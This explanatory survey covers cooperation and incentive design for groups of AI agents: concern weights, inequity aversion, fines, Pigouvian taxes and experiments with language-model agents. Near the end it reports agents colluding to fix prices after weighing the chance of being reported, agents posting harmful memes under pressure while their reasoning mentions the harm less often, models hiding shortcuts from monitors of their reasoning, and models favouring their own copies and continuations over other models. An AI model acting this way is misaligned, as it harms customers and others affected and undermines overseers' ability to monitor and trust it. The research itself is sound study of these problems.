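Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it. This combination raised the share of cases caught to 32 percentage points above that of an ordinary team.

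The same remedy worked best in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well. Neither gap looks like free-riding, since no agent received less reward for fixing the program. The coders had a common goal, but none of their assignments included checking the result.

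### One agent for each user

In the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, some agents stopped other users' jobs. This was one of four settings in which the researchers compared a team of agents, one per user, with a coordinator that served everyone. The table gives Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Team | Coordinator | Team with a remedy |
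|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs on a shared computing budget | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Code changes before a release deadline | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Urgent appointments at a full clinic | 71% | 84% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

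The team agents' lack of a common goal may not fully explain their failures, because the coordinator also had everyone's information in one place and many of the failures didn't benefit any user. On the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and an idle agent gets nothing done for its own user either. In the clinic, when Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had all the facts 57% of the time.

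The remedies also differed. On the computing budget, a lead told to create as much value as possible solved the problem for the smaller teams. The clinic agents needed firmer instructions, above all not to give urgent patients a substitute for a same-day visit. Among the personal assistants, putting a lead in charge of checkout made no difference. The special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent often ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the request was honoured in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the check.

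### Nine jobs and two servers

Groups can fail even when every agent already has the right incentive. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to submit it to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine could succeed. A status report still listed A as broken, but the agents also saw a newer record of a job that A had completed. With four of the five models, the agents then sent practically every job to A, which processed six while B stood idle.

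Each agent was rewarded only for getting its own job done. With all nine at A, an agent that stayed had a six in nine chance of getting its job done, while one that moved alone to B was certain to succeed. A shared reward would have favoured the same move, because it raises the group's total from six jobs to seven. But if all nine agents reason this way, they all move to B, where only two jobs get done.

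Identical agents with identical information can still choose at random. If each picks A with a probability of about 0.74, they complete 7.4 jobs on average, the most they can achieve without something to tell them apart. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different number, with no explanation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6 completed jobs to 7.25, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from about 5 to 7.25. When all nine agents saw the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol completed only 5.1. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending every job to A regardless of the numbers until the researchers gave it a rule for using them.

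*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a related experiment in which groups of four agents had a common goal of getting as close as possible to one third of their members to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the square of the distance from one third, which is 0.007 if one agent takes part and 0.111 if none do. Agents choosing independently at random would average 0.056. When all four saw the same identification code, about 90% of groups chose unanimously and the average loss was around 0.2, worse than if nobody had taken part. When each agent saw a different code, the average loss fell to 0.05 or less.

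A designer could get all eight jobs done by rewarding two particular agents for using server B and the rest for using A. This would work because it gives the agents different roles, and a list assigning each agent to a server would do the same without changing anyone's reward.

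## Rewards that include concern for others

A designer can reward an agent with its own result plus part of another agent's. In the orchard, each harvester would then receive

reward = own crates + w × neighbour's crates

The concern weight is w. When w is 0, the reward leaves out the neighbour. When w is 1, both machines receive the total, and when w is below 0, the reward becomes comparative. The table gives the reward of the machine that chooses the row.

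| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 4w |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 + w |

Defecting gains a machine 1 crate and leaves its neighbour with 3 fewer, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting once the concern weight w satisfies 3w ≥ 1. A weight of one third therefore removes both greed and fear.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a threshold of this kind to measure how far the players' interests conflict with the group's. They add k times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest k at which some outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. In the harvester game, a player who defects alone from the best outcome gains 1 crate, while the total falls from 6 to 4. The selfishness level is the player's gain divided by the group's loss, or 1/2. This is equivalent to a concern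 weight of 1/3, because the total includes the player's own crates, which makes w equal to k/(1 + k).

### A weight that stops one harm and leaves another

Suppose a harvester can also steal two crates from its neighbour's conveyor, but loses half a crate in doing so. It gains a net 1.5 crates and the neighbour loses 2, so stealing increases the harvester's total reward only when w, the weight on the neighbour's reward, is below 0.75.

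| Act | Actor gains | Neighbour loses | Pays until w reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Theft that costs 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Theft that costs 0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.95 |

At w = 0.5, the two machines would never block each other, but each would steal from the other, leaving both half a crate worse off. A designer who tested them only for blocking would think the weight was high enough. Every wasteful act becomes unprofitable only at w = 1, which is the same as a shared reward and has the same problems with noise and lazy agents.

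Apt and Schäfer find that some games have an infinite selfishness level, among them a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. Suppose two harvesting machines each choose how many hours to pick, and each hour of picking yields 12 crates minus one for every hour the two machines work in total. The best plan is 3 hours each, which gives each machine 18 crates. A machine that stays six minutes longer gains 0.29 crates and its neighbour loses 0.3, so staying raises the machine's reward unless w, the weight on its neighbour's crates, is about 0.97 or more. Preventing shorter overstays requires a weight even closer to 1, so no weight below 1 keeps both machines at exactly 3 hours.

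Partial concern is more useful than the infinite level suggests. With no concern, each machine picks for 4 hours and gets 16 crates. At w = 0.5, each picks for about 3.4 hours and gets 17.6 crates, achieving four fifths of the possible improvement.

### Envy and guilt

A concern weight values the neighbour's crates equally whether the neighbour is rich or poor. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt instead proposed, in 1999, a model of people who dislike unequal results. For player i among N players with payoffs r, it is

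U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The first sum covers players ahead of i, and the second covers those behind. Researchers call the α term envy and the β term guilt.

In the harvester game, a lone defector now gets 4 − 4β, which is no better than cooperating if β is at least 1/4. Guilt this strong removes greed, but the victim now gets −4α, so envy increases fear. The game becomes a Stag Hunt in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Envy can also reward sabotage. If a machine trails its neighbour by at least two crates, it can give up half a crate to jam the neighbour's conveyor and narrow the gap by 1.5, which raises its reward if α is above 1/3.

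Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added these terms to the rewards of agents trained in groups of five. Agents seldom eat at the same moment, so the researchers compared running totals of each agent's rewards, with older rewards gradually counting for less.

One of their games, Cleanup, has become a standard test. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in a field, but the apples depend on water from a separate area that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level. Cleaning earns nothing and takes a player away from the field, so each player does best if others clean. The second game, Harvest, is a version of the orchard that agents can strip bare. In both games, players can fire a beam that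 fines another player.

Ordinary learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups with the guilt term learned to cooperate, and two of the five agents consistently did much of the cleaning. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal. Even one envious agent was enough, because it fined the others for overpicking, though the fines used up a large part of what the group earned.

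Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what an agent can do about inequality. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, the right response is to leave an apple alone, and whether that reduces a lead depends on where the remaining apples are. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. These signals therefore seem to help partly by penalising an act immediately, long before most of its harm appears.

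### A target for the division of rewards

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes between competitive people, who want the largest lead over others, prosocial people, who want the largest combined total, and altruistic people, who want the most for others.

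McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a reward. They express the division of rewards as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and reduce an agent's reward in proportion to the distance between this angle and the agent's target. The angle is 0° if the others get nothing, 45° if everyone gets the same and 90° if only the others get anything. Since it depends on a ratio, one crate each and three crates each both give 45°. An agent with a target of 45° prefers three only because its own crates still count in its reward.

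The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a game set in an orchard where a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. The table shows the average total return per group.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
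| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

An equal division was thus a poor target in Cleanup, where agents that all get nothing are already equal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 45° agents, though, because McKee and colleagues chose the penalty strength that worked best for altruists. In uniform altruistic populations, a few agents also received most of the rewards, since the agents all favored leaving the apples to others but some still had to eat them.

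### When one caring agent is enough

In a Stag Hunt, an agent can earn more for itself by caring about its partner. Suppose two hunters get 2 each if both hunt the stag, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 2. A hunter that counts only its own payoff will hunt if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 3/4. If it gives its partner's payoff a concern weight of 1, a probability of 3/8 is enough, because it now also counts the loss its partner would take by hunting alone.

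The agent more willing to hunt then does so more often, and its partner learns that hunting is rewarding. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that a class of learners settles only on joint hunting if either player cares enough about the other. In their two-player experiments, making one agent care worked almost as well as making both care.

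The effect was less reliable in larger groups. When four agents each played only with a fifth, making that central agent care about the others could change the result for everyone. When all five played with one another, or when a project's success depended on the member that contributed least, even several agents that cared about others might not help. Peysakhovich and Lerer also advise against concern weights above 1, since an agent may then give up more than its partner receives.

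### Concern without seeing others' rewards

All these rules require each agent to know the others' rewards. A simulator can supply them, but companies that build competing agents have little reason to share them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same predictor to estimate the other agents' rewards. An agent that has learned that an apple is worth 1 assumes that another agent also gets 1 for eating an apple. Agents no longer need to be given each other's rewards, but they still need access to each other's observations and actions during training.

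One test was the game Escape Room, in which agents at the door each receive a reward of 10 only if at least three of the five agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The highest possible total reward is 17. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever, but agents that estimated one another's rewards reached 17 under two of the three kinds of social preference tested.

In Cleanup, agents that saw the true rewards and valued one another's gains collected the most apples (1,530), but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that estimated those rewards collected about 12% fewer apples and divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Their estimates included what each agent was likely to earn later. Without this, an agent cleaning the river would look poor just before it benefits from its work, and an agent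 eating apples would look richer than it is.

The look-ahead became a weakness when Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to its surroundings. Inequity-averse agents then reacted to inequities that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed. Agents that valued others' gains without comparing them kept cooperating, as long as the estimates changed how strongly each agent learned from its actions and did not change its reward.

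The estimates also assume that agents value the same things. In one version of Cleanup, two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 and the others at 1. Estimated rewards still led to a more even division than true rewards did, but no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

### Exploitation by agents that don't care

A harvester with a concern weight w above one third cooperates whatever its neighbour does. If the neighbour's reward counts only its own crates, the neighbour defects every day, taking 4 crates and leaving the first harvester none. The first harvester still cooperates because that gives it a reward of 4w, which is more than the 1 + w it would get by defecting too. No value of w makes it cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because defecting changes each harvester's crate count by the same amount whatever the neighbour does.

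The guilt term looks safer in the harvester game because a machine with only that term still defects against a defector. But Hughes and colleagues found that agents with this term were easy to exploit in Cleanup, where cooperation lasted only when nearly the whole group had it.

Exploitation matters less if one designer trains every agent. If an agent will meet strangers, the designer can combine concern for others with a response to how the partner behaves. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) uses an algorithm by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich that trains one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. The agent switches to the punishing policy when it detects that its partner has defected. Concern for others then shapes what the agent tries to achieve with a cooperative partner, but doesn't commit it to letting other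 partners exploit it.

### Considerate agents on the wrong road

Concern for others can also keep agents in a bad arrangement that self-interested agents would abandon. Suppose two harvesters carry fruit to the barn by a north or a south path. Either path takes 10 minutes if one machine uses it, or 20 minutes each if both do. Machine A also needs a 15-minute detour to reach the north path, and machine B needs one to reach the south path.

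If A starts on the north path and B on the south, each trip takes 25 minutes. A could cut its own trip to 20 minutes by moving to the south path, but this would lengthen B's from 25 to 35. If A counts only its own time, it moves. B then moves to the north path, and both trips take 10 minutes. If w is above 1/2, each agent stays where it is to spare the other, and both trips continue to take 25 minutes instead of 10.

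Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 how bad this can get in congestion games, where the cost of a road or server depends on how many agents use it. If costs rise in a straight line with the number of users, the worst equilibrium can cost up to

(5 + 4w)/(2 + w)

times the lowest possible total. This is 2.5 with no concern and 3 at w = 1. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, extended the result to agents with different weights. They explain that an agent's move can affect many others, so an altruist finds more moves unacceptable and more arrangements become stable.

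These figures describe the worst case among all such games. Concern for others also makes good arrangements stable. Chen and colleagues show that the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the lowest possible, so it is optimal at w = 1. If all agents choose one server each from the same list, concern also improves the worst equilibrium, from 4/3 of the lowest cost to the lowest cost. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) study traffic in which only some drivers are altruists. They find altruists are guaranteed to help in a class of simple networks if every driver can use every route and no part of the network resembles Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's trip longer.

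Agents can also escape a bad arrangement if somebody publishes a good one. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci (2024) have each agent count the delay it would cause the others if they followed the published plan. In the orchard, the plan puts A on the south path and B on the north. Machine A then counts the delay it would cause B by staying on the north path, even though B isn't there yet, so it moves. If the plan is optimal and agents give the delay they would cause others the same weight as their own, every equilibrium in which agents don't choose at random is optimal too.

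### Different ideas of a fair outcome

Under almost any idea of fairness, both machines in the harvester game should cooperate, but many other games have several cooperative outcomes that favour different players. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021) uses a repeated game in which two agents get nothing unless they choose the same plan. One plan gives them 4 and 1, which is the higher total, and the other gives them an equal 2 each. Alternating between the plans gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is best if fairness means maximising the product of the two payoffs.

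The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both dislike inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both agents in the last pair were trained to cooperate, yet each would have done better by giving way. Telling both to "cooperate" would not have helped, because each was already cooperating by its own standard. In a more complicated game, the 2021 agents wrongly treated a partner with a different standard of fairness as a defector and punished it.

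Stastny and colleagues propose agents that each have a list of acceptable fairness standards. When such an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard on its list, it chooses again from the list until the two agree. In their experiments with the two plans, coordination failed only when the partners' lists did not overlap. However, a flexible agent paired with a stubborn one always ends up with the stubborn agent's preferred outcome. Each designer therefore has a reason to keep the list short, although two short lists may not overlap. The designers could avoid this problem by agreeing on a standard before training, but that becomes harder as their systems grow more complex.

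### Telling concern from self-interest in language models

Designers don't set a weight on others' rewards for most language-model agents, and these agents may cooperate for reasons other than concern for others. A harvester that values its neighbour's reward and one that cooperates only to avoid retaliation can behave identically until the last day, when retaliation is no longer possible. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) proposes experiments that separate these explanations by changing one part of the situation at a time.

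| What the researcher changes | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Whether future partners learn of the choice | More cooperation when they do suggests self-interest |
| The form of help, from credits to tasks the partner prefers | Help that is unlikely to bring a return suggests concern |
| A description of the partner that shouldn't affect any return | A change in behaviour suggests concern |
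| A description of the partner that should affect the return | No change is evidence against self-interest |

Each reading depends on an assumption about what the change does, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several readings. They tried this in a simulated economy where models earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits per round for upkeep and were shut down if their balance fell below zero. Each model chose between packages of tasks and payments that covered both itself and another model.

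OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own (a concern weight of 1) if that model was described as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It valued other models' credits less. It often accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. The wording couldn't affect any return, so the difference is evidence of something other than self-interest. It is weaker evidence of stable concern, which shouldn't depend so much on a label. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave away more credits when future partners would learn of its choices, so self-interest played a part too. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, showed a similar mixture of motives.

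Claude Fable 5.1 weighted nearly every partner's credits as heavily as its own and accepted shutdown to keep the other model running. Making its choices public had little effect, which suggests that reputation was not the reason for them. It was less protective of a partner that spent spare credits on video games. When the models were told that the evaluation would be repeated and scored on average credits, Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies, while the other two mostly kept more for themselves.

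The models' explanations did not reliably reflect these differences. A motive that had clearly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices sometimes barely appeared in its reasoning summaries. Perrault and Wilder present the results mainly as a demonstration of the method, because current models' behaviour changes so much with how a task is framed that a concern weight measured in one setting may not hold in another.

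## Penalties set by the designer

A designer can penalise a harvester for harming its neighbour, by deducting reward, instead of making it value the neighbour's crates. The penalty may apply to a named act, such as blocking a path, or to an effect, such as each crate the neighbour loses. To penalise acts, the designer has to know in advance which ones are harmful and then detect them. Penalising effects doesn't require a list of acts, but somebody has to measure what others lost.

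### Fining a named act

Suppose an inspector catches a blocking harvester with probability p and fines it F crates. Blocking then costs the machine an extra pF crates on average. If an act gains an agent g and costs it c before any fine, it stops paying once

pF ≥ g − c

This deterrence condition comes from Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime. In the harvester game, defecting brings one more crate than cooperating whatever the neighbour does, so pF must be at least 1. If the inspector catches a quarter of defections, the fine must be at least 4 crates. At exactly 4, cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff. Above 4, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, which removes both greed and fear.

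| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters | Variance the fine adds to a defector's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 |

For an agent that maximises its average reward, a fine's effect depends only on the product pF, so a designer could inspect less often and set a larger fine. But a trained agent learns about the fine only from experience. At a 1% chance of detection, a machine defects a hundred times on average before its first fine, and until then each defection appears to be worth one crate more than cooperating.

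The fine must be larger if the inspector sometimes fines innocent machines. If this happens with probability q, the condition in the harvester game becomes (p − q)F ≥ 1. With p at 25% and q at 5%, the fine has to be at least 5 crates, and a fine of 5 crates makes a machine that always cooperates lose a quarter of a crate a day on average.

### Harm that is hard to see

The chance of detection usually differs between acts. Suppose the inspector notices blocking half the time. The harvester can also loosen a belt on its neighbour's conveyor, which the inspector notices 5% of the time. The harvester gains only 0.8 crates from this, and the neighbour loses 4. The fine is the same for both acts.

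| Fine | Gain from blocking | Gain from loosening the belt | What the machine does | Effect on the joint harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Blocks | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.6 | Loosens the belt | −3.2 |
| 16 | −7 | 0 | Has no reason to do either | 0 |

With a fine of 4, blocking disappears and the inspector catches far fewer offences, yet the orchard loses more fruit than without a fine. A designer who judged the fine by the number of offences caught would think it had worked. A fine of 16 deters both acts, but no fine deters an act that the machine can hide completely.

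Likewise, if a designer penalises a language model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning them without taking any fewer.

### Parents who paid to be late

Fining people can increase the behaviour the fine is meant to reduce. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels per child (about $2.70, less than a babysitter earned in an hour) for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine from the seventeenth week.

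| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The deterrence condition assumes that a fine changes only the cost of the act. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the daycare fine also gave parents information. The contract stated the opening hours but not what would happen to parents who came late, so they could imagine something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. If a parent had feared a 2% chance of losing a place worth 1,000 shekels, coming late would have had an expected cost of 20 shekels, and the fine would have cut it to 10. This also explains why lateness did not fall when the fine ended, since parents still had no reason to expect anything worse.

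Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, emphasise a different part of the argument, that people may think paying buys them permission to do what the rule had prohibited. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A credible threat of something worse should reduce lateness if parents had learned that the centre was lenient, but if they had stopped seeing lateness as wrong, the centre would have to restore the norm as well.

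Gneezy and Rustichini suppose that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual, and they don't claim that every fine increases the behaviour it punishes. Lateness was a mild offence that was certain to be noticed, so the result is weak evidence about serious offences that usually go unnoticed.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data from Gneezy and Rustichini's first day-care study. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes him objecting that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under the fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest in families that had often been late before. The repeated result makes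 a fluke less likely, though the same researchers ran both studies.

If a trained agent has no norm about punctuality, a fine can't weaken that norm and only lowers the agent's reward. A language model might respond more like the parents in the day-care studies. Suppose a model is as reluctant to block a neighbour as it is to lose n crates. It then blocks only if g > c + n. If a stated fine adds to this reluctance, blocking becomes less attractive. If the model instead treats the fine as all it owes for blocking, the condition becomes g > c + pF, and any fine with pF below n makes blocking more likely. The day-care studies can't show which way a language model would respond.

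### Charging for the effect on others

The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that people who harm others through their business should pay a tax equal to the harm. In the harvester game, a defection leaves the other machine with 3 fewer crates whether that machine cooperates or defects, so the Pigouvian tax on defecting is 3. The table shows the reward of the machine that chooses the row.

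| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

In both columns, cooperating now leaves the machine 2 crates better off than defecting. A defection also reduces the joint harvest by 2 crates, so the machine's incentive matches the joint interest.

With certain detection, a fine slightly above 1 would also have removed any gain from blocking, but the tax covers acts that the designer never thought of. If a machine finds a way to gain 1.5 crates by making its neighbour lose 2, the tax makes the act unprofitable even though no rule names it. The tax also permits useful acts that a ban would prevent. If a machine can save 5 crates of overripe fruit by crossing its neighbour's rows, and the delay makes the neighbour lose 1 crate, the machine pays 1, keeps 4 and goes ahead. A flat fine of 6 for crossing would have exceeded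 the machine's gain, so it would have left the fruit to rot.

Measuring the effect is harder than spotting the act, because the designer needs to know how many crates the neighbour would have picked if the machine had behaved differently. Difference rewards are hard to calculate for the same reason. The neighbour may know best, but it gains by exaggerating its loss if it receives the tax as compensation or if its own reward depends on finishing ahead. If the designer can measure the harm on only a quarter of days, the tax on those days has to be 12 crates instead of 3.

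Fair competition also harms rivals. When one of the three water sellers in the earlier example undercuts the agreed $2.15 by a cent, it sells all 90 bottles and its daily profit rises from $19.50 to $57.60, while its rivals lose $39 between them. A tax equal to the rivals' losses would leave the price-cutter with $18.60, less than it made before, so the tax would keep the price high, as a cartel would.

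The 90 cents that the price-cutter loses by cutting its price is exactly what the customers save, so it would break even if the designer also credited it with their savings. A tax on effects therefore has to count everyone affected, including people who aren't playing the game, to handle competition correctly. The designer could instead exempt losses from fair competition, but would then have to list which acts are fair, and that list would probably be incomplete.

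### Making honest reports pay

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, deals with part of the measurement problem. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent

payment = others' best total without the agent − others' total in the chosen outcome

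Suppose three harvesters want the only truck going to market, and the trip is worth 10 crates to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If all three report these values honestly, A gets the truck. Without A, B would have gotten the truck, so A pays 7 crates and gains 3 overall. B and C pay nothing, because leaving either of them out would not change the result for the others.

If B reported 11 to get the truck, it would pay 10 for a trip worth 7. If A reported 6 in the hope of a lower price, it would lose the truck and its gain of 3. After the payment, an agent is left with its own value plus the others' total, minus the best total the others could have had without it. Its report can't change the amount subtracted, so it does best when the designer maximises the true total, which happens if the agent tells the truth.

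This result requires the designer to control the outcome. In the orchard, the designer does so when it assigns a truck, but not when a machine drives into its neighbour's path. The result also assumes that each agent reports independently. If B agreed to report 4, A would pay 4 instead of 7 and B would lose nothing, so A could reward B for agreeing.

### Penalties in training

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020), an early study of penalties for breaking stated rules, trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. Agents earned 1 for each completed task and lost 0.1 per time step. The researchers then added penalties for using machines, leaving the marked paths, colliding, and moving while an emergency signal was on.

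These rewards were calculated similarly to potential-based shaping, which leaves equilibria unchanged. In most of the experiments, though, the shaping and the learning algorithm used different discount factors, so the penalties did not cancel out and could change which policies were best.

Small penalties were enough to keep agents on the paths, but preventing collisions required larger ones. Penalties for breaking the ordinary rules reduced violations with both four and eight agents, but slowed the work only with eight.

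Agents gained nothing by breaking most of these rules, because the simulation left an item unchanged at the wrong machine and stopped an agent that tried to leave the path. The emergency signal was a better test of whether agents would follow the rules, since they could finish sooner by ignoring it. When six agents faced every penalty from the start, they learned to obey the signal but failed to finish their tasks within the time limit. When the researchers let them learn the tasks first and added the remaining penalties halfway through training, the agents obeyed the signal and finished on time.

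All these agents worked towards a common goal. Ritz and colleagues expected such rewards to be much harder to write for self-interested agents with opposing goals, but thought penalties for unfair play might bring larger benefits in that case.

Some harm has not yet cost anybody anything when the agent finishes its work. A harvester that leaves a gate locked overnight takes no crates from its neighbour that day, but the neighbour may not be able to pick any the next morning. *Be Considerate*, a 2022 paper by Parand Alamdari, Toryn Klassen and colleagues, proposed rewarding an agent partly for what others can still achieve in the state it leaves behind. In simplified form, the addition is

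w × Σ P(V) × V(s)

where s is the final state, each V gives the future reward that another agent could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that this V is the right one. If the neighbour has an even chance of needing the gate, and would lose 3 crates if it found the gate locked, locking it costs the harvester 1.5w.

The designer no longer has to know exactly what the neighbour wants, but still needs a reasonable list of possibilities. In *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), Klassen, Alamdari and Sheila McIlraith extended the concern about side effects to what others know. A machine that moves a ladder may leave its neighbour just as able to use it, but wrong about where it is.

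### Telling language models about a penalty

Unlike a penalty in training, which changes an agent's policy, a penalty during a task only gives a language-model agent more information, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose memes about news events and posted them to simulated online communities, earning "karma", a score based on upvotes. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented invented claims about public figures as fact.

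In the right community, a post earned six times the meme's base score. The simulation removed harmful posts 30% of the time, and the agent then earned nothing and lost four times the base score. A harmful meme earned an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 times its base score, while a good harmless joke earned six times its own. Harmful memes had somewhat higher base scores, but in all 98 events the best harmful meme was still worth less than the best joke, so the penalty easily met the deterrence condition.

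The models weren't told these payoffs. They were warned that harmful memes might be removed, but not that such memes earned less on average, and they seemed to expect edgy content to earn well. Deterrence depends on the gain and penalty an agent expects, so a penalty large enough to make harmful behavior unprofitable can still fail to deter it.

In a tournament among the ten models, agents picked harmful memes 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal and 63.3% of the time after a round with one. Penalised agents did not become safer in the next round.

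Some of this gap arises because the agents that made harmful choices more often also had more posts removed. The agents' overall rates of harmful choices ranged from 21.7% to 91.7%. If every agent had kept to its own overall rate regardless of penalties, the expected rates would be roughly 45% after a clean round and 50% after a removal. On this rough estimate, the mix of agents explains about 5 of the 29 percentage points. But even a rational agent need not change its behaviour after a removal if it already knew the risk and thought it worth taking, because it would learn nothing new from one penalty.

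Changing the risk itself is more informative. When Sakib and colleagues told agents that the chance of removal was 50% instead of 30%, harmful choices did not fall. They went from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral instructions and from 40.4% to 42.6% under pressure, with both changes within the margin of error. But four models under pressure did respond to a lower risk, choosing harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often when the stated chance was 20% than when it was 30%.

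The pressure included another penalty, which eliminated agents from the simulation if they missed a karma target. In a controlled comparison of three models, adding this rule in calm language raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Neither threatening language alone nor an instruction to pursue karma aggressively raised them. The designer had penalised low earnings, but the harmful choices that became more common earned less on average.

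Pressure also made the harm harder to spot in the models' reasoning. Models called 88% of the memes harmful when shown 92 of them with no market or score. When they chose the same memes under pressure, they mentioned harm or risk in only 53% of cases, so an inspector relying on those mentions would have missed many of the harmful posts. The ten models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer their developers' latest, and newer models may respond differently.

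In the vending tests, the prospect of a penalty seemed to influence Claude Opus 4.8. In one case described by Andon Labs, the model wondered whether another agent could report it for fixing prices. It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but that it could see no rule against coordinating prices. It then accepted the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. On another occasion it turned down a cartel as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rejected collusion, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

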